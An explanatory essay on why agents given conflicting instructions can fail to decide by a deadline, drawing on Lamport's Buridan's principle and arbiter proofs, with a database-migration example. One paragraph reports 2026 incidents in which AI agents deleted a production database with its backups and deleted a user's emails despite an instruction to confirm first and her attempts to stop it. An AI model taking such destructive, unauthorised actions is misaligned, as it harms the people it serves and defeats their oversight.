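# Indecision in AI agents given conflicting instructions, and the limits of deciding by a deadline

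## What it takes to settle a conflict between instructions in time

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal and chooses its own steps. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts an ordinary software process, which executes a program, with an agent, which generates and revises courses of action under limits of information, resources, authority and time. Agents often take instructions from more than one party. The company that deploys the agent, called the operator, sets its task, and a user then adds requests while working with it. Instructions conflict when the agent cannot follow all of them in its current situation, whether they come from one source or several.

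Suppose an operator tells an agent to finish a database migration tonight. The agent copies customer records from an old database to a new one, checks the copies, and permanently deletes the old database at 02:00. During the evening, a user tells the agent to stop if the error rate "looks too high". If nearly every record copies cleanly, the agent can follow both instructions. If a fifth of the records arrive damaged, it cannot, and it should presumably stop. At an error rate of about 2 percent, the agent has to judge whether the instructions conflict at all, because the user didn't say what rate would be too high.

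### Graded evidence, two options and a deadline

The difficulty comes from three conditions. The evidence varies continuously, so an error rate can be 1.9 percent or 1.99 percent. The agent must either delete everything or delete nothing, because a partial deletion is worse than both. It must also decide by a deadline.

The problem goes away if any one of these is removed. If the user had asked the agent to stop when a certain file was missing, and the agent had recorded at noon that the file was there, it would have a clear yes or no to work from. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) gives everyday examples for the other two. Someone who cannot choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road must choose left or right before reaching it, unless the driver can stop first and take as long as needed to choose.

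A *discrete decision* is a choice among a few options with nothing in between, such as stop or continue. *Bounded time* means a time limit, fixed in advance, that holds for every possible input.

A *continuous device* is one whose state at any given time changes only slightly if its starting conditions change slightly. Such a device can still end up in very different places from nearly identical starts. A ball released near the top of a ridge is continuous in this sense, although it rolls into one valley or the other. Two balls released very close together, on either side of the crest, are still close together a second later. They eventually part, but the closer together they start, the longer that takes.

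A *near tie* is an input for which the reasons for two options are almost equally strong under the agent's own rule. A reading of 2.01 percent is therefore a near tie for an agent whose threshold is 2 percent, but not for one whose threshold is 5 percent. A language model weighs an instruction like "looks too high" without any explicit threshold, so possibly nobody knows which inputs are near ties for it.

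Time can be the graded quantity. Suppose the user sends a plain "stop" that reaches the agent at almost exactly 02:00. The message is unambiguous, but whether it came before the deletion began is a matter of degree, since arrival times vary continuously. An *arbiter* is a device or component that decides which of two competing requests wins, for example the one that came first. Lamport uses the word more broadly, for any device that makes a discrete decision from a continuous input, and gives the standard example from inside a computer. A keyboard or disk sets a flag when it needs attention, and before each instruction the processor must decide one way or the other whether it has seen the flag. It hardly matters which way it decides, since it can serve the disk just as well one instruction later.

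The same holds for near ties in general. When the error rate is right at the agent's threshold for stopping, stopping and continuing are about equally good by the agent's own standards, and either is acceptable. The harm comes when the agent does neither, or does part of each.

### Four ways to fail

*Indecision* means not having chosen an option by the deadline. At 02:00 the agent is still weighing the error rate, and what happens next depends on how the rest of the system is set up. If a scheduler is set to delete the old database unless the agent cancels, it does so even though the agent never chose deletion. If the deletion waits for the agent's command, the database remains past the operator's deadline. In both cases the outcome is the *default action*, which is what the system does if the agent has decided nothing else by the deadline.

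*Vacillation* means switching back and forth between options without carrying one through. The agent halts the copying at 01:40, resumes at 01:44 when a clean batch arrives, and halts again at 01:51. Each reversal uses up time needed to carry out either option. Lamport describes a driver at a railway crossing who starts to cross, hesitates, and moves between brake and accelerator several times as the train approaches. He treats this as the form indecision takes in people, and the two overlap, since a vacillating agent may well have settled nothing by 02:00. But an undecided agent can be silent, while a vacillating one logs many actions, so a monitor that only checks for silence will miss vacillation.

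A *split decision* occurs when two parts of one system act on different answers to the same question. For example, the component that deletes the old database might read the agent's output as "go", while the component that routes customers' orders reads it as "stop" and keeps writing new orders to the old database. Those orders are lost, though either a clean stop or a clean migration would have kept them. In Lamport's electrical example, zero volts stands for 0 and five volts for 1. An undecided circuit may put 2.5 volts on a wire, which some of the circuits downstream will read as 0 and others as 1.

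The fourth failure is a *timely wrong choice*. The agent decides at 01:50 and deletes the old database at 02:00, but the new copies turn out to be unreadable. Two incidents from 2026 look like this. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent that misread a routine task at a rental software company and destroyed the company's live database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. In the other incident, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to "Confirm before acting" (Fortune, 2026), but it deleted hundreds of Yue's emails anyway. Yue repeatedly tried to stop it remotely and eventually had to intervene physically, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

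These cases make the migration example realistic, because agents can already delete things permanently, and nine seconds leaves a person little chance to step in. But neither account describes an agent that ran out of time to decide, so they aren't evidence that indecision is common.

A guarantee of timeliness would not have helped PocketOS. Timeliness alone is easy to guarantee, because an agent that always deletes at 02:00, whatever the error rate, is never late. Lamport makes the same point about drivers. Always waiting for the train would remove the decision, but no one will sit at a crossing for a train that is an hour away. A useful guarantee must therefore also require the agent to continue when errors are clearly low and stop when they are clearly high, while settling every case in between by the deadline.

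### "Usually quick" and "always within a limit"

Engineers can often show that a system decides quickly on average, but this does not guarantee that it will decide by a deadline. Suppose an agent has an even chance of deciding at the end of each second it spends undecided. It needs two seconds on average, but after ten seconds about one decision in a thousand is still open (1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024), and after a minute roughly one in a billion billion is. The probability never reaches zero, so no time limit holds for every case.

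Whether the gap matters depends on the deadline and how often the agent runs. With ten seconds to decide and a thousand such migrations a night, this agent will miss about one deadline a night on average, but with a minute to decide, nobody will ever see it fail. Lamport observes that a processor could wait for its arbiter before starting the next instruction, and that with good circuits this would barely slow it down, because the expected wait is small. Most processors cannot wait, because a clock starts each instruction on schedule.

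Testing cannot show that an agent will always decide by a deadline. If the slowest of ten thousand trial migrations was decided in four seconds, that is evidence of how long decisions usually take, but a reading closer to the line between the agent's options than any the testers tried could take longer. Testing also cannot prove that no time limit exists because, as Lamport points out, an arbiter that has failed to decide for a week might still always decide within a year.

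The word "bounded" has another, easily confused meaning in writing about agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which real decision-makers have limited information, computing power and time. On that view, an agent behaves correctly if it decides reasonably given what it knows and can do. This is a sensible standard for the quality of a decision, but an agent could meet it on nearly every night of the year and still have no answer at 02:00 on one of them, and the deletion would go ahead anyway.

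### The hungry man, the donkey and the robot

The puzzle began as a remark about astronomy. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle reports the view of Anaximander, an earlier Greek philosopher, that the earth stays in place because it sits at the centre and has no more reason to move one way than another. Aristotle compares this to a man who is extremely hungry and equally thirsty, stands at the same distance from food and drink, and so must stay where he is. Aristotle thought the argument about the earth failed because fire placed at the centre would be just as evenly balanced, yet it would move outward, each portion toward the nearest part of the edge. This solution works only for things that can usefully divide, so it doesn't help the hungry man.

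In the usual telling, which came later, a donkey stands midway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The donkey is named after John Buridan, a philosopher who taught at Paris in the fourteenth century, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan* notes that it appears nowhere in his writings. Buridan held that when the goodness of an option is unclear, the will can defer its choice and send the matter back for more thought. The donkey probably began as a parody of this doctrine by later critics, who found it absurd that freedom should consist in doing nothing. The parody leaves out that Buridan allowed deferral only where the intellect judges it good to consider the matter further. This matters for deadlines because it makes deferring something one has to decide on.

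In the science fiction story *Runaround*, Asimov (1942) moved the problem to a machine with conflicting instructions. Two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun, so they send a robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool. The story's robots follow three laws, in order of priority: they must not let humans come to harm, they must obey orders, and they must protect themselves. Speedy was expensive to build, so the manufacturer strengthened its self-preservation. The engineers gave their order casually, which made it weaker than usual, and gas near the pool corrodes iron. The danger grows as Speedy approaches, until self-preservation exactly balances the order. Speedy circles the pool at that distance, four times in two hours, while the engineers' equipment fails.

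If the laws were applied strictly in order, Speedy would walk into the gas, because obedience outranks self-preservation. Such a ranking, fixed in advance, of whose instruction wins in a conflict is called a *priority order*. Developers of today's language models write them too, and experimenters have begun to measure the results. The ranking fails in the story because Speedy's brain weighs the laws against each other. Each law acts as a "potential" whose strength varies with the circumstances, so a weakly given command can balance a strong aversion to danger and leave Speedy stuck.

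### Why an exact tie is the easy case

Most people who hear about the donkey propose a tie-breaking rule, such as going left if the piles are equal. That works for an exact tie. The engineers in *Runaround* try something similar. To drive Speedy back to them, they throw jars of oxalic acid near the robot, because the acid gives off more of the harmful gas in the heat. Speedy retreats, slows, and then drifts inward again to a new circle. One of them realizes that "we can only change the position of balance". They free Speedy by going outside both rules, when one engineer walks into the lethal sunlight and the law against letting humans come to harm outweighs everything else. Even then, Speedy takes one step forward and stops, and comes only when the man is close to collapse.

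The same is true of the migration. Let *e* be the error rate in percent, and suppose the agent continues when 2 − *e* is positive and stops when it is negative. The balance point is then 2 percent. With a bias *b* toward stopping, the agent continues only when 2 − *e* − *b* is positive. If *b* is 0.5, the agent clearly stops at 2 percent, but the balance point has moved to 1.5 percent. Any bias up to 2 leaves a balance point, at 2 − *b*. A bias above 2 removes it, but the agent then stops whatever the error rate is, so it no longer takes the error rate into account.

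Another proposal is to add a third option, such as pausing to ask a person whenever the agent is unsure. Lamport argues that the agent must then decide whether it is unsure. If it continues below 1.8 percent, stops above 2.2 percent and asks in between, it has two balance points instead of one. Asking may still be worthwhile if hesitating between "continue" and "ask" does less harm than hesitating between "continue" and "stop", but it does not limit how long the agent can take to decide.

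An operator wants to know whether anyone can build an agent that follows the evidence where it is clear and still settles every case by 02:00. Lamport proves that this is impossible for continuous devices, a result he calls Buridan's principle. An AI agent runs on a digital computer and compares stored numbers, so the proof may not apply to it. If no guarantee is possible, the operator needs to know how often agents will fail and in which of the four ways. Lamport had no figure even for drivers at railway crossings. He wrote that the chance of indecision putting a car in front of a train is very small, but that no one knew whether that meant "once in an eon or once a year".

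## Proofs that no continuous device always decides by a deadline

Lamport proves the principle using the donkey. One pile of hay is at position 0 on a line and the other is at position 1. The donkey starts at a position *x* between them, and *A<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is its position *t* seconds later. A donkey that reaches a pile stays there, so *A<sub>t</sub>*(0) = 0 and *A<sub>t</sub>*(1) = 1 at every time *t*. Lamport assumes that every physical mechanism, including the donkey, is continuous, so for any fixed *t*, a small change in *x* makes only a small change in *A<sub>t</sub>*(*x*).

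With *t* fixed at one hour, the donkey's position after that hour goes from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. Because this position varies continuously with *x*, it takes every value in between. Some start therefore leaves the donkey at exactly one half, and nearby starts leave it close to one half, so a whole interval of starts leaves it at neither pile. The same holds for any fixed deadline, including the time the donkey takes to starve, although the interval may be much narrower for later deadlines.

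The argument doesn't depend on how the donkey chooses, so the donkey can have a favourite side or a rule for ties. *x* can be any graded quantity. In the migration example, *x* would be the error rate and *A<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) the voltage on the wire that carries the agent's answer, with zero volts for "stop" and five for "continue". If everything between the evidence and the wire is a continuous device, then for some range of error rates the voltage will be between zero and five volts at 02:00.

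The same argument applies to Lamport's driver at a railway crossing. Suppose the train reaches the crossing at time 0. A driver who reaches the stop sign long before the train is on the far side of the track at time 0, and one who reaches it after the train is still on the near side. By continuity, some arrival time in between puts the car in the middle of the track at time 0. Because the track has width, a range of arrival times puts the car somewhere on the track at that moment.

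A continuous driver can't exactly follow even a cautious rule, such as crossing if the train is more than 20 seconds away and otherwise waiting. A driver who did would get safely across after arriving 20.1 seconds ahead of the train but would still be at the stop sign after arriving 19.9 seconds ahead. A continuous driver can't jump between those outcomes, so for some arrival times near 20 seconds, the driver sets off late, or slowly, or stops halfway. A crossing gate can only make a collision less likely. Lamport argues that it could come down on the roof of a hesitating driver's car and slow the car enough for the train to hit it.

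Scientists outside computing were slow to accept this. Lamport recalls that *Science* rejected the paper, with one reviewer praising its philosophical importance and another suspecting "an elaborate joke". He also recalls that editors at *Nature* kept raising objections until he gave up. *Foundations of Physics* published it in 2012, 28 years after he wrote it.

### The aeroplane and the balloon

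The donkey and the driver each have two options with nothing in between. To test whether a wider choice would be enough, Lamport considers two aeroplanes on a collision course. If positions are measured relative to one of them, the problem becomes that of a single aeroplane flying north toward a motionless balloon. The pilot can pass to the left, to the right, above, below or at any angle in between, but unlike the driver heading for a tree, the pilot cannot stop first.

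Lamport assumes that the aeroplane always continues past the balloon, and that if it starts far enough to one side (east, west, above or below), it passes on that side. The possible starting positions lie in a vertical plane, and a rectangle in that plane can be made so large that every point on its border is far enough out for the second assumption to apply. If the aeroplane starts from each border point in turn, the points where it draws level with the balloon form a closed loop around the balloon.

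The next step is to shrink the rectangle steadily to a single point. The loop also shrinks to a point, without jumps, so at some stage it must cross the balloon, just as a rubber band around a post can't shrink to a point without cutting through the post. The start corresponding to that crossing leads to a collision, and so does a whole region of starts around it, because the balloon has a size. The formal proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a disc to itself leaves at least one point where it was.

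A continuous range of actions helps when a mixture of two good actions is also good, as with two flavours of ice cream. It does not help with the balloon, where the good actions form a ring around a bad one, so a mixture of two good actions can be bad.

Control engineers face the same problem when they write steering rules. In an example from *Stability and stabilization*, a dog has to reach a cat on the far side of an obstacle, and somewhere in the field the dog's rule must switch abruptly between going left and going right. A theorem by the mathematician John Milnor implies that the starting points from which a smooth rule brings the dog to the cat and keeps it there must form a region with the same basic shape as an unbroken plane. The field has a hole where the obstacle is, so no smooth rule can work from every starting point.

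### The general form

*On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017), first circulated in 1976, states the principle for any device that chooses among finitely many outcomes. Engineers used the word "glitch" for a circuit that hangs between two answers. The paper's example is a device with two input wires, *a* and *b*, each of which carries one voltage pulse at some time between 0 and 1. The device must send out a positive pulse if *a* came first and a negative one if *b* did. If the two arrive too close together to tell apart, the device may send either output, but it must send one of them.

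Lamport and Palais treat the device as a map from the whole history of its input to the whole history of its output. The proof then needs three facts:

1. The map is continuous, so similar inputs give similar outputs.
2. The inputs are *path-connected*, which means that one can turn any input into any other gradually without leaving the set of possible inputs. In the example, one slides the arrival times of the pulses.
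3. The outputs that contain a decision before a fixed time *r* are not path-connected. No gradual change leads from an early positive pulse to an early negative one through outputs that are all early pulses.

A continuous map turns a gradual change of input into a gradual change of output, so the outputs the device produces are path-connected. They therefore cannot all be decisions made before a given time *r*, and for any *r*, some input must leave the device undecided at that time.

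The proof depends on which outputs count as close. Lamport and Palais call two outputs close if their values stay close throughout some long stretch of time, whatever happens afterwards. By that standard, an output whose pulse starts at time 1,000 is close to an output with no pulse. The output can therefore change gradually from a positive pulse to a negative one. The positive pulse comes later and later until it never comes, and then a negative pulse appears in the far future and comes earlier and earlier. Whatever the deadline, every such gradual change passes through outputs that come after it.

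Under this definition, a flip-flop, the circuit that stores a single 0 or 1, is continuous because its state at any particular time, such as a deadline, depends continuously on its starting state. People who object that it can't be continuous, since it always ends up in one state or the other, are describing its final state, which does jump as the starting state varies.

Only the first fact, continuity, is usually hard to establish. For a device described by ordinary differential equations, which describe how finitely many quantities change over time, standard theorems give continuity under mild conditions. Lamport and Palais knew of no general result for partial differential equations, which describe quantities spread out in space, such as the temperature across a chip.

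The second fact can be false, and then a device may be able to decide by a deadline. A gap in the inputs matters even in purely discrete models. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) considers two computers exchanging unreliable messages and codes each possible message history as a number from 0 to 1. It proves that the computers can agree within a fixed number of rounds exactly when these numbers leave some interval empty.

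### How the delay grows as the tie gets closer

Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, complained that many people treat the topological argument as a complete proof. The proof also has to show that the device is continuous, and a device specified only in 0s and 1s doesn't look continuous. Branicky proved continuity for the arbiter, with a calculation that also gives a figure for how long near ties take.

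Branicky's arbiter is a box with two buttons. If someone presses one button at least *T<sub>a</sub>* seconds before the other, the box must select that button. If the presses are closer together, it may select either. In both cases, it must produce its answer within *T<sub>d</sub>* seconds, and the answer must not change until someone resets the box. Branicky proves that no choice of *T<sub>a</sub>* and *T<sub>d</sub>* makes such a box possible. Even if *T<sub>a</sub>* is an hour and *T<sub>d</sub>* is a week, no box can always meet the specification.

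The theorem assumes that the box is finite in size, deterministic and *time-invariant*. Together, the last two mean that the same presses from the same starting state always have the same result, no matter when they begin. The theorem also assumes finite gain, which limits how strongly the box can amplify small differences. Formally, there is a number *L* such that if two states of the box are a distance *d* apart, their rates of change differ by at most *L* times *d*.

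Imagine two identical boxes in slightly different states that receive the same inputs from then on. The distance *d* between their states can grow at a rate of at most *Ld*. A quantity that grows at exactly *L* times its own size grows like e<sup>*Lt*</sup>, where e is the constant 2.718..., so after a time *t*

*d*(*t*) ≤ *d*(0) e<sup>*Lt*</sup>.

If *L* is 1 per second, the difference can grow by a factor of at most about 2.7 each second and about 22,000 in ten seconds. A small enough starting difference will therefore still be small at the deadline.

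Suppose some box meets the specification. It selects button 0 when button 0 leads by *T<sub>a</sub>*, and button 1 when button 1 leads by *T<sub>a</sub>*. It must also select one of the buttons at the midpoint of the range of leads between these two cases, so one half of the range has different answers at its two ends. Repeatedly halving the range, each time keeping a half with different answers at its ends, produces pairs of inputs as close together as one likes, with opposite answers at the deadline.

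Opposite answers require states that are at least some minimum distance apart, because the output depends on the state with finite gain. Two inputs that differ by a time δ produce states that differ by at most a constant times δe<sup>*LT<sub>d</sub>*</sup> at the deadline. For small enough δ, that is less than the minimum, so a device that always decides by the deadline cannot exist. The same inequality shows that telling apart two inputs that differ by δ takes at least (1/*L*) ln(*K*/δ), where *K* is a constant of the device and ln is the natural logarithm.

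Branicky then describes an idealized device that does about as well as this bound permits. Its state is a single number *x*, which starts at 0. While only button 0 is down, *x* rises by 1 per unit of time, and while only button 1 is down, it falls at the same speed. Once both are down, *x* moves away from 0 at the rate *Lx*, as a ball near the top of a ridge rolls faster the farther it has rolled. The answer is complete when *x* reaches 1 or −1.

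Let button 1 follow button 0 after a short time ε. At that moment *x* equals ε, and from then on it equals ε e<sup>*L*(*t* − ε)</sup>. It reaches 1 at the time ε + (1/*L*) ln(1/ε), which for any ε up to 1 is no more than

(1/*L*) ln(1/ε) + 1.

With *L* = 1, this gives:

| Time between the presses, ε | ln(1/ε) | Time within which the device answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 13.8 | 14.8 |
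| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 20.7 | 21.7 |

Making the race a thousand times closer adds only 6.9 time units to the wait. With a deadline of 10 units, the device remains undecided only when the presses are less than about 0.000045 units apart. With a deadline of 20 units, they must be less than about two billionths of a unit apart. A larger gain also helps, since *L* = 10 divides the logarithmic part of the wait by ten. A little extra time therefore makes the device much more reliable, but no finite amount of time or gain reduces the undecided range to zero.

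If the presses are exactly simultaneous, *x* stays at 0 forever. A balanced state like this between two stable states is called *metastable*, and a circuit can stay in or near it for an unpredictable time. Branicky concedes that the device is idealized, because it has to start at exactly 0 and any noise would disturb it.

### Removing the deadline

In 1993, Mendler and Stroup showed in *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct* that even an arbiter that could take as long as it needed would not work perfectly for one common task. In this task, two processors share a bus, the set of wires over which they transmit data. If both transmit at once, they corrupt each other's signals, so each sends the arbiter a request and waits for a grant.

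Mendler and Stroup require the arbiter to accept requests at any time. It must eventually grant a request that persists, or one of two that compete, but it must never grant both at once. It may not withdraw a grant while the processor is still requesting the bus, and it must clear the grant soon after the processor stops. They set no limit on how long the arbiter may take to grant a request.

Their proof uses a map with the time of the first processor's request on one axis and the time of the second's on the other. A point is red if the arbiter eventually grants the first processor's request, and blue if it eventually grants the second's. Every point has a colour because the arbiter always grants one of the requests eventually. Both colours occur because the arbiter grants a request that comes long before the other.

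If a point is red, so are the points right around it, because when the grant signal is clearly on at some moment, slightly different request times leave it on at that moment. The same is true of blue. But two such regions cannot fill a square without overlapping, since any point on the border between them would have to be one colour, and the points around it, on both sides of the border, would have that colour too. So some points are both red and blue. At those points the arbiter grants both requests, and since it may not withdraw either, both processors get the bus at the same time, which is a split decision.

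Mendler and Stroup note that their proof still allows an arbiter that never grants both requests, if it sometimes leaves both waiting forever. They also point out that engineers know how to make the failure rate arbitrarily small, and that commercial arbiters are extremely reliable.

Branicky doubted that the result matters much in practice. Any device with a metastable state has inputs that hold it there forever, as an exact tie does with the idealized button box, but real devices always have a little noise. *Proving Newtonian Arbiters Correct, almost surely* (Mitchell, 1996) gave this doubt a mathematical basis with a "toy" arbiter, a continuous model that never grants both requests and, with probability 1, eventually grants one. The states in which it stays stuck forever have a lower dimension than the full space of states, like a line on a sheet of paper, and a point chosen at random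 on the paper has zero probability of being on the line.

Mitchell's result is compatible with the one by Mendler and Stroup, because the toy arbiter does fail to answer some requests, but with probability zero. Branicky's doubt therefore seems right for a system that has no deadline. A deadline makes the problem much more serious, because the inputs that leave a device undecided at a fixed time fill an interval of nonzero width, and randomly varying inputs can fall within it.

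### Why the usual escapes fail

A proposal can get around the proofs only by making one of their premises false, and most proposals don't. The proposal must make the device respond discontinuously to its inputs, leave a gap in the range of possible inputs, or accept an answer that is neither option.

The proposed solution that Lamport hears most often is that a driver who can't decide whether it is safe to cross should stop by default. This fails for the same reason as asking a person when unsure, because deciding whether one is unsure can also be a near tie. Lamport found the same flaw in a 2008 *New York Times* opinion piece, which proposed a coin toss for very close elections to avoid lawsuits over the exact count. Lawyers would instead argue about whether the count was close enough for a coin toss, though Lamport admits that counting votes isn't quite an instance of the principle.

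A default on a timer doesn't require anyone to notice that the agent is undecided, but it still can't guarantee a decision by the deadline. The voltage of the signal that cancels the migration's scheduled deletion takes time to rise, and it may be halfway up at 02:00. The scheduler then has to decide whether the signal has arrived, so the near tie has moved from the agent to the scheduler. This can still be a large improvement, because a circuit may settle in nanoseconds what an agent would take minutes to decide.

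Adding a third answer such as "I don't know" does not solve the problem. As Branicky explains, the device then has three separate outputs instead of two, and a continuous map from a connected range of inputs still cannot produce separate outputs without also producing values in between. This is why the agent that could pause and ask a person had two balance points instead of one.

A detector of indecision would have to give a yes-or-no answer about a voltage that may be only just outside the normal range, so it is also an arbiter. Branicky mentions an author who correctly traced the arbiter problem to metastable states and then proposed feedback links that would report when a signal had changed. Branicky replies that the arbiter problem would be trivial if a component could do this reliably.

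In *Metastability-Containing Circuits*, Friedrichs, Függer and Lenzen (2016) credit Leonard Marino with the general proof, in 1981, that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability. They prove a version of this result for a discrete model of circuits. They also show why the rest of a system cannot treat a metastable, or undecided, signal as a 0 or 1 whose value is unknown. A circuit that computes "*x* or not *x*" outputs 1 whether *x* is 0 or 1, but if *x* is metastable, it can output 0, 1 or a metastable signal.

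Detectors can still be useful without a deadline. *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem* describes an arbiter that checks whether its flip-flop is in the metastable region. The arbiter appears to be highly reliable and quick on average, but the processes that depend on it have to stop while it decides. In the migration, waiting for the arbiter would mean letting 02:00 pass.

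### Noise and quantum measurement

Adding noise doesn't guarantee a decision by the deadline, even though nobody can balance a ball on a knife edge for long. Lamport accepts that random vibrations make it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose, but it can still starve by accident. If the ball starts at a random position, a vibration is as likely to keep it on the edge as to knock it off. Lamport and Palais treat noise as one more input, so the device can still hang for as long as before, but nobody can predict which inputs will make it hang. *Macromodular Computer Design* reports, from a mechanical analogy, that noise didn't change a flip-flop's average response to inputs near the balance point.

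Noise can help, however, when it acts on the device throughout. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (Elamvazhuthi, 2026) studies the dog's problem of getting past obstacles to a target, which no smooth rule can solve from every starting point. Elamvazhuthi adds random pushes whose strength grows with the square of the distance to the target, so they fade out as the moving object arrives. With a suitable pull toward the target, the object then homes in on it with probability 1 from any starting point, and the average time it takes to get close is finite.

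That improves on a rule that never decides from some starting points. But whatever the deadline, some runs will still miss it.

Measurement noise can even make failure more likely. A smooth steering rule may fail only from a set of starting points so thin that a random start has zero probability of landing in it. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) warns that arbitrarily small measurement errors can thicken this set enough to make that probability positive. An engineer who wants to benefit from noise therefore has to control where it enters the system.

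Quantum measurement is the hardest possible exception to rule out, because it seems to be truly discontinuous. Measuring an electron's spin, one of its physical properties, along a given direction always gives "up" or "down", with nothing in between. Lamport imagines using this to read the flag that a disk sets when it needs attention. The flag controls a magnet that sets the spin of a passing electron, and a second magnet deflects the electron up or down into one of two detectors. If the flag is only half set, the result is unpredictable, but it should still be up or down, and it comes within the time the electron takes to reach a detector.

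Lamport replies that for the device to give an answer by the deadline, the electron must start within a bounded region of space. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that confining it this way spreads out its possible speeds, with no upper limit. There is therefore some chance that the electron travels so fast that the second magnet hardly deflects it and it flies between the detectors. A real apparatus of this kind produces a continuous spread of hits with two peaks, and assigning a hit to one peak is again a discrete decision based on a continuous quantity.

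This rules out only one device. Lamport says he has no general argument for quantum mechanics, and offers what amounts to a conjecture. If a measurement that takes bounded time has some chance of giving a value near *x* and some chance of giving one near *z*, it must also have some chance of giving a value near any *y* in between. Anyone who found an exception could use it to build a perfect arbiter. In the version published in 2012, Lamport added that physicists had later analysed the electron apparatus carefully and reached the same conclusion about it.

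### How far the proofs reach

These proofs show that the undecided interval has some width, but not how often indecision happens. The width could be one part in a thousand or one in a trillion trillion. According to Lamport, donkeys don't starve because the range of starting positions that would lead to starvation is too narrow for anyone to hit even by trying. A shorter deadline widens the range, and a driver at a crossing has only seconds to choose, compared with days for a donkey.

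Lamport guesses that some computers failed once or twice a week because of this problem before designers knew about it. A test circuit that searches for the balance point can make an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds. That is a thousand times longer than usual and would ruin a calculation that runs on a fixed clock, but the arbiter does still decide.

The proofs also do not show that any real device would wait without limit. Continuity concerns infinitely small differences, which no experiment can observe. Lamport compares it to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. No measurement can confirm that an orbit is exactly an ellipse, but the law correctly predicts that measurements will come out close to one. Lamport and Palais conclude that if a continuous theory describes a device closely, the device must occasionally take far longer than usual to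 decide, but that an approximate theory cannot settle whether the wait is unbounded.

The proofs also apply only where continuity holds. Branicky found that some reasonable mathematical models of machines that combine continuous motion with discrete switching allow a perfectly reliable arbiter, because switches in those models change state instantly and never stop partway. An engineer who models a processor this way can prove that it always decides on time, but the proof applies to the real processor only if its switches never stop partway either.

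## Whether the proofs apply to digital agents

A program that compares two stored numbers always returns an answer. The processor subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign of the result. This takes the same few clock cycles whether the numbers are 2 and 5 or 2 and 2.0000001. A language model is a much longer calculation of the same kind. It writes text in short pieces called tokens. Each token takes a limited amount of arithmetic, and the operator can cap the number of tokens, which also stops models that get stuck repeating themselves.

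A capped model may stop before it has written an answer, so a cap alone does not guarantee a decision. The operator can also fix this with a few lines of code, because the model computes a score for each possible next token at every step. The code cuts off deliberation at 01:59, compares the scores for "continue" and "stop", and acts on the higher one, choosing "stop" if they tie exactly. This agent settles every case by 02:00, and the theorems about Buridan's donkey do not rule that out.

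The proofs don't cover decisions based on stored numbers, because they require a range of inputs without gaps, and stored numbers have gaps. An agent that checks a million records may count 19,999 or 20,000 damaged ones, but nothing in between. Branicky notes that the arbiter problem does not arise in synchronous settings, where a shared clock times every signal, because the possible inputs are then disconnected. Mendler and Stroup explain that the clock's pulses control when the other signals change and how long they last, so no circuit has to react to a signal that is halfway through a change.

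### Where continuous quantities come back in

Physical measurements must be converted into digits before a digital agent can use them. Suppose the user had told the agent to stop if the disks got too hot. A temperature sensor produces a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number. The converter is a continuous device making a discrete decision, so Lamport's proof applies to it when the voltage lies on the border between two numbers. Choosing the wrong one does little harm, since both represent almost the same temperature. The danger is that the converter does not settle in time and passes on a bit that is neither 0 nor 1.

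The arrival times of messages bring the problem back, as the disk's flag does for the processor. Two computers with separate clocks always have this problem, because their clocks drift relative to each other and a signal from one can reach the other at any point in its cycle. Mendler and Stroup add that when software engineers prevent two programs from using the same resource at once, they usually assume that hardware engineers can supply a suitable two-state device. A programmer who puts a lock around the deletion therefore relies on a circuit to which the proofs apply.

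The agent's own reasoning starts only after all this. It is not subject to the kind of indecision the proofs describe, but it has a different weakness.

### Two out of three

If a rule answers "continue" or "stop" for every error rate from 0 to 5 percent, and gives each answer at least once, then for any distance δ, however small, two error rates less than δ apart get different answers. Branicky's repeated halving for the button box shows this. So does moving from a "continue" rate to a "stop" rate in steps shorter than δ, because the answer must change during at least one step.

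Branicky proves the same lemma for any connected range of inputs, not only for a line. If a rule gives each of two answers somewhere in the range, then there are inputs as close together as we like that get different answers. Otherwise the rule would be continuous, and a continuous rule could not go from one answer to the other without passing through values in between. The lemma assumes nothing about how the rule works or how long it takes, so it covers a neural network as well as a single line of code. Stored numbers have a smallest step, such as one record in a million. If we move in those steps from an input that gets one answer to an input that gets the other, the answer must change at one of the steps.

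A designer can therefore have at most two of three things: a discrete answer for every input, a time limit, and insensitivity to tiny changes. With a threshold of 2 percent, the choices look like this:

- A program that stops above 2 percent always answers on time. It deletes the old database when 20,000 of a million records are damaged and keeps it when 20,001 are.
- A continuous circuit with a deadline never jumps like that. For some error rates close to the threshold, its output at 02:00 is 2.5 volts, which is no answer.
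- An agent that keeps refining its measurement until it is certain which side of 2 percent the rate is on gives only discrete answers, and a small enough change in the rate would not alter any of them. At exactly 2 percent it goes on measuring forever.

Rounding the rate or adding a bias toward stopping moves the jump without removing it. The Asynchronous Research Center (2022) at Portland State University compares a circuit's balance point to a continental divide, which someone with a shovel can move but not eliminate.

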